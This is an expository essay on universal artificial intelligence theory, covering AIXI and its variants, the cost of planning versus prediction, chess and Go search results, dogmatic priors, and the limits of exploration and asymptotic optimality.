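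An average is much easier to estimate than a long chain of best choices. A program can draw 10,000 possible futures at random, predicting both the percepts and its own actions, and average their rewards. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average is at most 0.005, no matter how many futures are possible. No equally simple shortcut exists for finding the best action at every step. Self-AIXI is uncomputable because it relies on universal mixtures, but it suggests a different way to build approximations.

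Self-AIXI can also go wrong where AIXI would not. Suppose a game pays 6 points for going right, while going left leads to a second choice, between 10 points and nothing. An agent that knows the game and searches through it will go left and take the 10. An inexperienced Self-AIXI might predict that it would be equally likely to pick either option at the second choice. It would then value going left at 5 points and go right. If it reached the second choice, it would take the 10 points, but if it keeps going right, it may never get the data to correct this prediction.

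Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable value must not be much larger after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environment. In the example, whether the agent meets it depends on which policies the second mixture contains and how much weight each one has.

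Given this condition, Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero, with value measured under the universal mixture of environments. The proof also requires that the two mixtures include the true environment and Self-AIXI's own policy, and it gives no rate of convergence. They also ran small experiments with a compression-based predictor and a sampled tree search to estimate values. Their approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

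*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal even without the off-policy condition. The proof uses techniques developed for AIQI, the agent that predicts only its own total reward. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but it acts at random on a small fraction of steps. Random actions would eventually take the player in the example to the second choice. For any margin, however small, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its value in the true environment eventually stays within that margin of the best possible. Hutter's 2024 textbook had listed optimality without a model of the environment as an open problem.

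AIQI's guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that at least one of the predictors it starts with must be correct. This is hard to satisfy because the rewards they predict depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on its predictors. The known way to satisfy it uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

These results support the prediction view, since they show that an agent can replace a search with predictions of its own actions or rewards. But the guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent with the right model and enough computing power can play its first game perfectly, while Self-AIXI at first values each move on the assumption that it will keep playing badly.

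### What a capable agent must be able to predict

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues in the other direction, from good action to good prediction. It proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals has learned to predict its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities do not change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state, follows a deterministic policy and accepts goals of up to n successive subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

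A researcher can extract an agent's predictions by giving it either-or goals and recording its actions. Suppose she wants to know how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it. She tells the robot to push the door 100 times, returning to it after each push. The robot can choose between two versions of the goal, one in which the door must open at most r times and one in which it must open more than r times, and its actions show which version it is betting on. If the true probability is 30%, a competent robot will bet on "more than r" when r is 10 and on "at most r" when r is 60. The robot switches at about r = 30, so the researcher can infer the 30% without looking inside it.

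For a true probability p, the error in this estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Raising n to 1,000 lowers this bound to about 0.02. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) reveals the probability to within about 0.07 if it can handle about 900 subgoals in a row. An agent that can handle long chains of subgoals must therefore predict accurately, even if it often fails.

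Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, contrary to the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n. The theorem also assumed full observation, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

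The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not whether the chance is 51% or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the agent's policy.

Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is compatible with AIQI, which has no model of its environment and is still nearly optimal in the long run. AIQI pursues a single reward, so it only needs to know how its actions affect that reward. The agents in the theorem, however, must do well at whichever goal they are given, and knowledge that is useless for one goal may be essential for another.

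The theorem shows that good action requires prediction, but the prediction view depends on the converse, that good prediction is enough for good action. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn an accurate model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. They also note that their proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, so the agent need not use that model to plan.

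Richens and colleagues say that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. With unlimited computing, the implication would therefore hold in both directions for these environments, since an agent that could predict everything could also work out what to do. With limited computing, only the direction they proved, from acting well to having an accurate model, still holds.

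### Planning without a time limit

The prediction view thus depends heavily on Hutter's assumption of unlimited computing. Planning takes almost nothing but computation, so the assumption makes it easy by definition, while an agent still has to collect the data it needs for prediction. On a real machine, planning and prediction are both demanding. A beginner who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what any move will do to the board but will still lose to a good player.

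Judged by the state of the theory, action is a harder problem than prediction, and Hutter's division between conceptual and computational problems does not favour prediction as the harder part either. On his web page, Hutter defines a "formal solution" as a rigorous definition that picks out the solution uniquely. Solomonoff had already solved prediction in that sense. In 2012 Hutter described the theory of passive prediction as "essentially closed". He told Fridman that its theorems hold after a finite amount of data, whereas many of those on action describe only the long run. He said that AIXI might converge quickly in ways nobody can yet prove, or that a fault in the model might make it slow.

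Hutter answers complaints about computing by comparing AIXI to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess. A minimax player picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the strongest reply. No computer can apply the rule to all of chess, but programmers approximate it by cutting off most branches of the search and estimating how good the remaining positions are. Hutter wants AIXI to serve as the same kind of standard for general intelligence. He concedes that it is "completely useless from a practical point of view". A definition of intelligence that took computing limits into account would be more useful, he told Fridman, but nobody has found a satisfactory one.

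This is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a definition. It is much less helpful for deciding which part of an intelligent machine is hardest to build, and the history of chess suggests that it is planning. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Programmers knew the rules of chess the whole time. They lacked fast enough hardware and good enough ways of searching and judging positions.

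When Hutter and his colleagues built working versions of AIXI, they had to approximate both of its parts. They replaced Solomonoff's prior with a standard data compressor, and Hutter expects that "the better compressors get, the better this part will become". For planning, they needed a separate search algorithm, which they took from computer Go.

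## The view that planning is the hard part

Chess is hard to play even though it is easy to predict. The rules fit in a program of a few thousand characters, and even a perfect opponent adds only a few lines of code to search the whole game for the best reply. This environment therefore has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, and there is almost nothing left to compress, but no computer could finish the search.

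Hutter expects that AIXI could learn chess from its rewards alone. It would lose its first games and make many illegal moves. If illegal moves lost the game at once, it would soon learn which moves are legal, then which positions lose, and it would last longer and longer. Eventually it would win by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is rewarded. From then on, he writes, it "will right away reason that playing minimax is best" and beat all grandmasters. For a real machine, getting from knowing that checkmate is rewarded to playing that well is nearly all of what makes chess difficult.

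Hutter deliberately separates the amount of data an agent needs from the computing time it needs. His example is RSA, a widely used encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large primes. Decrypting a message requires finding the primes and then applying a simple formula. AIXI could learn this short rule from very little data, but finding the primes takes far too long on any existing computer. The example also shows that limited computing hurts prediction as well as planning, since someone with the public key and the encrypted message has all the information needed to predict the original text but still can't do it.

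### Counting the branches

Expectimax searches every sequence of actions and percepts out to the horizon. With 10 actions and 10 percepts, each step can go 100 ways, so a horizon of 10 steps gives 100^10 = 10^20 branches. A computer that checked a billion branches per second would need about 3,200 years to choose its first action, and each extra step would multiply the time by 100. Knowing the exact probabilities doesn't shorten the search unless many of them are zero.

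But a huge tree doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points to nim, in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but the winning strategy is easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column. Heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111, with three 1s in the last column, so the winning move is to take one object from any heap.

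Expectimax has a shortcut too, if each percept contains everything relevant about the agent's situation. There are then only 10 situations, or *states*, and many branches pass through the same state with the same number of steps left. The agent needs to calculate the value of each action only once for each combination of state and steps left. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, it calculates 1,000 values, each an average over 10 possible next states, which takes 10,000 small calculations instead of 10^20 branches.

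### When there is no shortcut

Complexity theorists study how the time a problem takes grows with its size. Ordinary chess has a fixed size, so they consider chess on an n × n board with more pieces. In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that if games can go on indefinitely, any program that decides for every position whether White can force a win needs time that grows exponentially with n. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) cites this result, which doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

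If White must win within a number of moves polynomial in n, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time as well, but nobody has proved it. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) showed that Go on an n × n board is at least this hard. These theorems concern the worst positions on ever larger boards, so they do not settle whether the 8 × 8 game has a simple winning rule.

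In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning in general. The agent knows its environment exactly because it has a list of every state and the probability of each result of each action. The difficulty of planning then depends on how much of the current state the agent sees. The table below gives their results, a later result on unlimited horizons, and the two on chess.

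| What the agent knows | What it sees | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of all states | The state | Limited, or unlimited with discounted or averaged rewards | P-complete |
| A table of all states | Nothing | Limited | NP-complete |
| A table of all states | Clues to the state | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| A table of all states | Clues to the state | Unlimited | Undecidable |
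| The rules of n × n chess | The board | Polynomial in n | PSPACE-complete |
| The rules of n × n chess | The board | Unlimited | Exponential time |

P-complete problems take only polynomial time, but using many processors at once probably doesn't speed them up much. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In the undecidable case, no program can always determine correctly whether there is a policy with an expected reward above a given level.

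Hidden states make planning harder because the agent has to plan for everything it might observe. A robot with a perfect map of an office may not know which of several identical corridors it is in, and its best route depends on what it sees along the way. *On the Computability of AIXI* notes that the limited-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions only give it information and never change the hidden state.

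The first row of the table is consistent with the last, even though a chess player sees the whole board, because planning with a visible state takes polynomial time *in the number of states*. A list of all chess positions would need something like 10^44 entries, while the rules describe the same positions in a few thousand characters. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) catalogues how the difficulty varies with the form of the description and other factors, up to problems that need exponential memory. The later journal version, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, gives a very compact description as one reason why an optimal policy can be provably impossible to compute in polynomial time.

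This matters for Hutter's argument because compression replaces a long table with a short program. The agent may need much less data to learn the program, but it still has to plan for the same number of states.

### AIXI with a time limit

Since no computer can run AIXI, Hutter designed a computable version called AIXI*tl*. It searches through complete agents, each a program of at most l bits that may compute for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle a program has to give an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

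1. Before the first cycle, it goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward under the universal mixture.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept, for up to t steps each.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes time on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, there are about 10^30 programs. A computer that ran a trillion of them per second would need 40 billion years per action. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

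Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the same limits, measured by the reward each can be proved to get. The result doesn't cover a program that acts well but has no such proof. AIXI*tl* can switch programs from one cycle to the next. Hutter acknowledges that this may cause trouble in a game like chess, where it is hard to take over someone else's strategy.

The factor of 2^l is not the cost of planning alone, since each program contains its own way of predicting and its own way of planning. Hutter also analysed a design that keeps the two apart. It forms a mixture of all environment programs within the limits and then runs expectimax on it, which takes time of the order of

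(number of actions × number of percepts)^horizon × 2^l × t.

Here the factor 2^l comes from not knowing the environment, and the first factor comes from planning. With 10 actions, 10 percepts and l = 100, planning takes less computation than learning for horizons up to 15 steps and more beyond that. Hutter dismissed this design as useless in practice. He wrote that even if the factor of 2^l didn't matter, the design would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force chess programs, which play very poorly in any reasonable time.

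### Degrees of uncomputability

One can also ask which parts of AIXI a computer could handle with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish several degrees of computability. A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any required accuracy and then stop. It is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer so that the answers converge on the right one. Such a program always has a provisional answer, but there is no way to know whether it has run long enough. Some quantities are not even limit computable.

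Solomonoff prediction is limit computable. The probability of the next symbol is the prior probability of the text with that symbol added, divided by the prior probability of the text so far. Estimates of both prior probabilities rise as more programs produce output, so their ratio can rise or fall for a long time before it settles.

The prior is not computable. Suppose a program could compute its predictions. A slightly longer program could then use them to print a sequence, at each step choosing a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The first n bits would have a prior probability of at most 2^−n. But because a program prints this sequence, that probability can never fall below the program's weight, which is a contradiction for large enough n.

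The results on planning come from *On the Computability of AIXI*:

| Task | With unlimited computing time |
|---|---|
| Nearly optimal planning in a known, computable environment | Computable |
| Exactly optimal planning in a known, computable environment | Limit computable |
| Solomonoff prediction of the next symbol | Limit computable |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, with a limited horizon or a revised definition of value | Limit computable |
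| AIXI as first defined, with an unlimited horizon | Not even limit computable, for at least some universal computers |

"Nearly optimal" means within any chosen margin of the best possible value. Allowing a margin helps when two actions have exactly the same value. A program that calculates both values ever more precisely can never confirm that they are equal, but an agent that accepts a small loss can pick either one.

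The last row has a different cause, which a margin alone does not fix. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended, and AIXI's original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. An agent following the original definition would choose the 0.01. *On the Computability of AIXI* revises the definition to count every reward the agent receives, which makes nearly optimal AIXI limit computable even with an unlimited horizon.

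This is good evidence for the prediction view. No version of AIXI is computable, because AIXI has to learn. With a limited horizon or the revised definition, adding nearly optimal planning to Solomonoff prediction does not increase the degree of uncomputability.

But a task counts as computable here even if it takes 10^100 years. Engineers can also replace Solomonoff's prior with an ordinary compressor or a neural network, which can run in practice. The planning tree would still have 10^20 branches, and that seems more relevant to building real machines than computability does.

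### The same network with and without search

Games with known rules make it possible to measure what planning adds. Modern programs for chess and Go typically combine a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines a small part of the tree. The network gives each move a probability P and estimates who will win from a position. The search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, asks the network for an estimate, and averages it into the value Q of each move along the way. At every position it follows the move with the highest

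Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.5 and N is 100. A move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.1 and 80 visits scores 0.21. Another with P = 0.1, Q = 0.2 and 4 visits scores 0.50, so the search looks at the second move next, although the network initially preferred the first.

The classic measurement comes from a 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which rated the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. Its network was rated at 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move, and the same network reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, and on the standard formula, a gap of 2,130 means that the weaker player would win about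 one game in 200,000. AlphaGo Zero without search was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion in 2015, but with search it was more than 1,400 points stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, made a similar measurement with a small chess network trained in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. Without search, the network was rated 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The search used the exact rules of chess and the network stayed the same, so the whole gain of 1,593 points came from planning. The first 100 searches produced half of that gain, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

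More search does not always improve play. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a learned policy for 13 × 13 Go against the same policy with search. The version with search scored 84% at 200 simulations per move, but 63% at 400 and 78% at 1,600.

Search also depends on how well the network evaluates positions. Braun trained a second network, less than a tenth the size of the first, to imitate it. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, slightly below the larger one's result with 1,000. Evaluating a position means predicting who will win, so good planning relies on a learned prediction even in a game with perfectly known rules.

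### Storing the results of search

A defender of the prediction view can also argue that a network can learn to predict what a search would find, and then skip the search. AlphaGo Zero's training already works partly this way. If the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of about 1/2. To learn these probabilities, it minimises −Σ π log p, where π is the share of the search each move received and p is the network's probability for that move. This is the average code length of moves drawn from the search. The network therefore learns to choose good moves by compressing the output of a planner, and its better predictions make the next search stronger. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero trains its networks in the same way, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes.

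A network trained on games played with search can play strong chess with little or no search of its own, but full search still adds a lot. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games in which Leela examined 600 positions per move. The network had a rating of 2,374 when it played its most probable move without any search. It reached 2,466 when it looked one move ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best. Leela with Chessformer networks and its full search won three tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine.

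It is hard to measure how much weaker the network is without search, because ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652, Leela at 3,444 and an earlier searchless network from Google DeepMind at 2,895. The first two ratings are from a list of chess engines, but the third is from fast online games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same searchless network got only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs.

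Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why copying a search isn't ideal for learning to play without one. The moves that a search examines most are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search afterwards. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a player without search is weaker and will reach different positions. They trained the Chessformer network further through self-play without search. It then solved 94.9% of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, so a brief search might well have corrected many of these errors.

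The results of planning still have to be computed before a network can store them. Braun estimates that training his network took about 100 billion simulated lines of play. Learning moves this computation from the game to the training, so its results can be used in many later games and carry over to positions that the search never examined. A Hutter Prize entry has no planner to learn from, so it can pick up the results of planning only where people wrote them down in Wikipedia.

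Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that when the state is partly hidden, there is most likely no general way to act optimally with polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited computation in advance. Stored results may let an agent do well in many such environments, but in the hardest ones it would have to keep searching or accept worse actions.

All these game programs have access to the rules, so they can try a move in simulation and take it back. An agent in an unfamiliar environment often has to take an action to find out its effect, and some actions can't be undone.

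## The view that an agent must also choose what to learn

An agent's actions determine what data it gets, so it may never learn about something important that it never tries. On this view, an agent could predict everything that happens to it, plan without limit, and still act badly because it explored too little.

### What an agent never finds out

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 at every step in a room with a closed door. If it goes through the door, it will earn either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and it can never come back. (Rewards in this section run from 0 to 1, and values use the same scale, so earning 0.5 forever is worth 0.5.)

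One predictor gives the good outcome a 49% chance and another gives it 51%. Going through the door is therefore worth 0.49 under the first, so the agent stays, and 0.51 under the second, so it leaves. While the door stays closed, both predictors compress the agent's experience to the same length, so more data from inside the room will never show which one to trust. Even if the agent opens the door, the code lengths will differ by only 0.06 bits.

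*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a harsher example from Hutter. The agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and nothing indicates which action is better. An agent that chooses wrong has missed a total reward of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. No learning method can prevent this, because the agent has to choose before it has any data.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. This *on-policy convergence* is all that remains of Solomonoff's guarantee. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error on the data that arrive. While the door stays closed, a mistaken belief about what lies behind it adds nothing to that total, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will correct the belief.

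The guarantee also relies on AIXI taking its actions as given and predicting only the percepts. A text compressor would treat a log of actions and percepts as one string. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that does the same. In their simplest environment, each percept repeats the agent's last action. They show that for some sequences of actions, a universal predictor of the whole string never converges to the correct prediction. No program can generate these sequences, so Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover them.

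A partial repair is to rescale the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Once they add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also don't know whether the agent would ever choose such awkward actions itself.

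### The dogmatic prior

The two predictors in the door example differed on a single action. Leike and Hutter showed that a prior can make AIXI stick to almost any rule of behaviour, as long as the rule keeps yielding some reward.

Take a computable policy such as "always press the left button". Let ξ be the ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys the policy. After the first disobedient action, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The *dogmatic prior* is

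ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small number. It is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some of its weight.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to every percept, so no evidence can separate them. With ε = 0.1, their weights are 0.5 and 0.05, which become 0.909 and 0.091 when scaled to add up to 1. If v is the value of continuing to obey, the agent faces this choice:

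| Action | Value under ν (weight 0.909) | Value under ξ (weight 0.091) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | v | v | v |
| Depart | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. Suppose the left button earns 0.2 at every step, and that under the ordinary mixture the right button would earn 0.9. The dogmatic agent values the right button at about 0.08 and keeps pressing the left one. It would learn that the threat is empty if it pressed the right button once, but it never does.

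The formula also gives the extra code length under this prior. On an obedient history, ξ′ gives the percepts 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times the probability that ξ does, so the code for the whole history is log₂(1/0.55) = 0.86 bits longer, even if the history runs to a billion steps. On any other history, ξ′ gives the percepts at least 0.05 times the probability that ξ does, so the code is at most log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits longer.

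4.3 bits is about half a byte, while the next winner of the Hutter Prize has to save more than a million bytes. Making the agent far more stubborn, with ε = 0.001, still takes at most 11 extra bits. The agent then obeys for as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the prior, with weights 1 − ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, this version adds at most 3.3 bits to the encoding of any history and none to that of obedient ones. An agent with this prior compresses everything that happens to it exactly as well as the ordinary mixture would.

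This counts heavily against conclusion (b) of Hutter's argument, that better compression leads to better action if the planning and the reward stay the same. The dogmatic agent and ordinary AIXI have the same planner and reward, and their predictors compress almost equally well, but the dogmatic agent may press the left button forever.

This example also counts against the narrower claim that better prediction *of reward* leads to better action. The earlier example, in which a predictor compressed pictures well but misjudged the reward, is compatible with that claim. Here, both predictors are equally good at forecasting the rewards the agent receives. They differ only in the rewards they predict for actions it doesn't take, and no compression score on its history can measure that difference.

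A defender of (b) can fairly object that the prior is contrived. Nobody would build it by accident, and the example doesn't show that good compressors usually make bad agents. But the defender then needs some criterion other than code length to rule out bad priors.

### The choice of reference machine

In Hutter's theory, the prior depends on a reference machine, the universal computer whose programs determine which environments count as simple. The choice of machine hardly matters for compression, because switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The number of mistakes that Solomonoff's predictor can make on a computable sequence also changes by at most a constant. These results are called *invariance theorems*.

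Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no invariance theorem. A difference of a few bits between two priors can change which action the agent takes, and therefore what data it receives. Those data may never include what it would need to correct the prior. A passive predictor receives the correcting data regardless of what it predicts.

Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would not exclude every bad machine. The machine behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can run any ordinary program after a prefix of about four bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is long for a complicated dogma but short for "always press the left button". The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

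Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine in 2010 without assuming a standard. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and asked which machines would turn up most often in the long run. He found that the process never settles into stable frequencies.

Leike and Hutter built another bad machine for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons. Each program on this machine starts with m random bits, one per step, and a 1 swaps the buttons for that step. Averaged over all these bits, both buttons have the same consequences, so AIXI is indifferent between all policies and its actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. The translator from the ordinary machine takes m bits, or 12.5 bytes for a lifetime of 100 steps. The construction fails if the agent lives longer than the m steps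 the machine was designed for. Leike and Hutter regard both this machine and the dogmatic one as unnatural.

Bad priors can lead to poor performance even when the task is only prediction. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. By on-policy convergence, it will also learn to predict its own low score correctly.

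An agent with a horizon of one step escapes this trap. When it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, it expects no reward for obeying, so it expects to lose nothing by guessing differently. A more general exception is an environment with finitely many observable states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other and its horizon keeps growing. The Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally there. It can explore everything again from scratch because that takes up a shrinking share of the future it cares about.

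Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property doesn't set AIXI apart. For example, a policy of always pressing the left button is Pareto optimal. For any other policy that would sometimes press the right button, some computable environment leads to the point where the two first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it does anything else. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the left-button policy in every environment.

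The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence doesn't establish that AIXI is the best agent either, because it also depends on the choice of reference machine. With a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing gets very nearly the highest possible score.

### Settling for good enough

Perhaps AIXI eventually learns to act well whatever its prior, even if it behaves badly at first. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for eventually acting well. Both use the gap, at each step, between the value of the agent's policy and the best value that any policy could achieve from that point on. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the average gap over its lifetime so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent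 can therefore keep making serious mistakes, as long as they become ever rarer.

In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. The conjecture fails because AIXI can stop exploring. Orseau's proof covers Bayesian agents with any universal prior, so even a perfectly natural reference machine wouldn't help.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent with two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to B never giving a reward, 1/4 to B giving one from the start, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later starting points. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's.

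Pulling A forever is worth 0.5. Trying B once at the start, and returning to A if B gives no reward, is worth ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore early. Suppose instead that it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never give a reward has then risen to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. This is less than the 0.5 from A, so the agent should stay with A. If B starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will keep earning 0.5 from A when it could earn 1 from B.

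Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. He proved that for any such agent there is a computable environment in which the gap stays at exactly 1/2 from some step on.

The agent in this example has calculated correctly. As *From AGI to ASI* points out, AIXI is optimal on average under its prior, not in every environment. It explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up, and exploring too much can be as bad as exploring too little. This is a good answer to anyone who calls AIXI irrational, but AIXI is still only as good as its prior, and the dogmatic prior is an example of how badly a prior can make it act.

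Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least with any computable way of discounting future rewards. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. An agent that learns to act optimally here must at some point stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment is the same, except that after this point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees no difference between the two environments, so it never unlocks the reward and always falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4.

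The same theorem also shows that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run a copy of the agent's program and reward whatever the agent would not do. If an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal, computable or not. To check an alternative properly, the agent would have to explore for about as long as it had already been running, which would keep lowering its average performance.

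### Ways to make an agent explore

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid some of these results, because no one can design an environment around the exact step at which it stops exploring. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore only about 14 times in the first million steps, but it will never stop exploring for good.

That schedule is still too simple for environments in general, since the agent might miss an opportunity that appears only at very rare steps. Researchers have proved guarantees for several more elaborate designs:

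| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | It acts on one environment drawn at random from its current weights | The expected gap shrinks to zero |
| BayesExp | In bursts, when it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold | The average gap shrinks to zero, if its horizon grows slowly enough |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | The gap shrinks to zero, if its horizon stays bounded |
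| AIQI, and Self-AIXI with random actions added | On a fixed small fraction of steps | The gap eventually stays below a chosen margin, given a grain of truth |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves the guarantee in the first row. Its agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it until nearly all the reward it cares about has arrived, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent would then ignore the threat. The chance of 50 draws in a row from the punishing environment is less than 1%. If the threat is empty, the agent will probably never obey it again after disobeying it once.

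A Thompson sampling agent can also waste many plays on exploration. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, and one of a hundred others always pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, a Bayes-optimal agent sticks to the first machine and loses 1 in total compared with an agent that knows which machine pays 1. The Thompson sampling agent tries about half of the others before finding the best one, and loses about 50.

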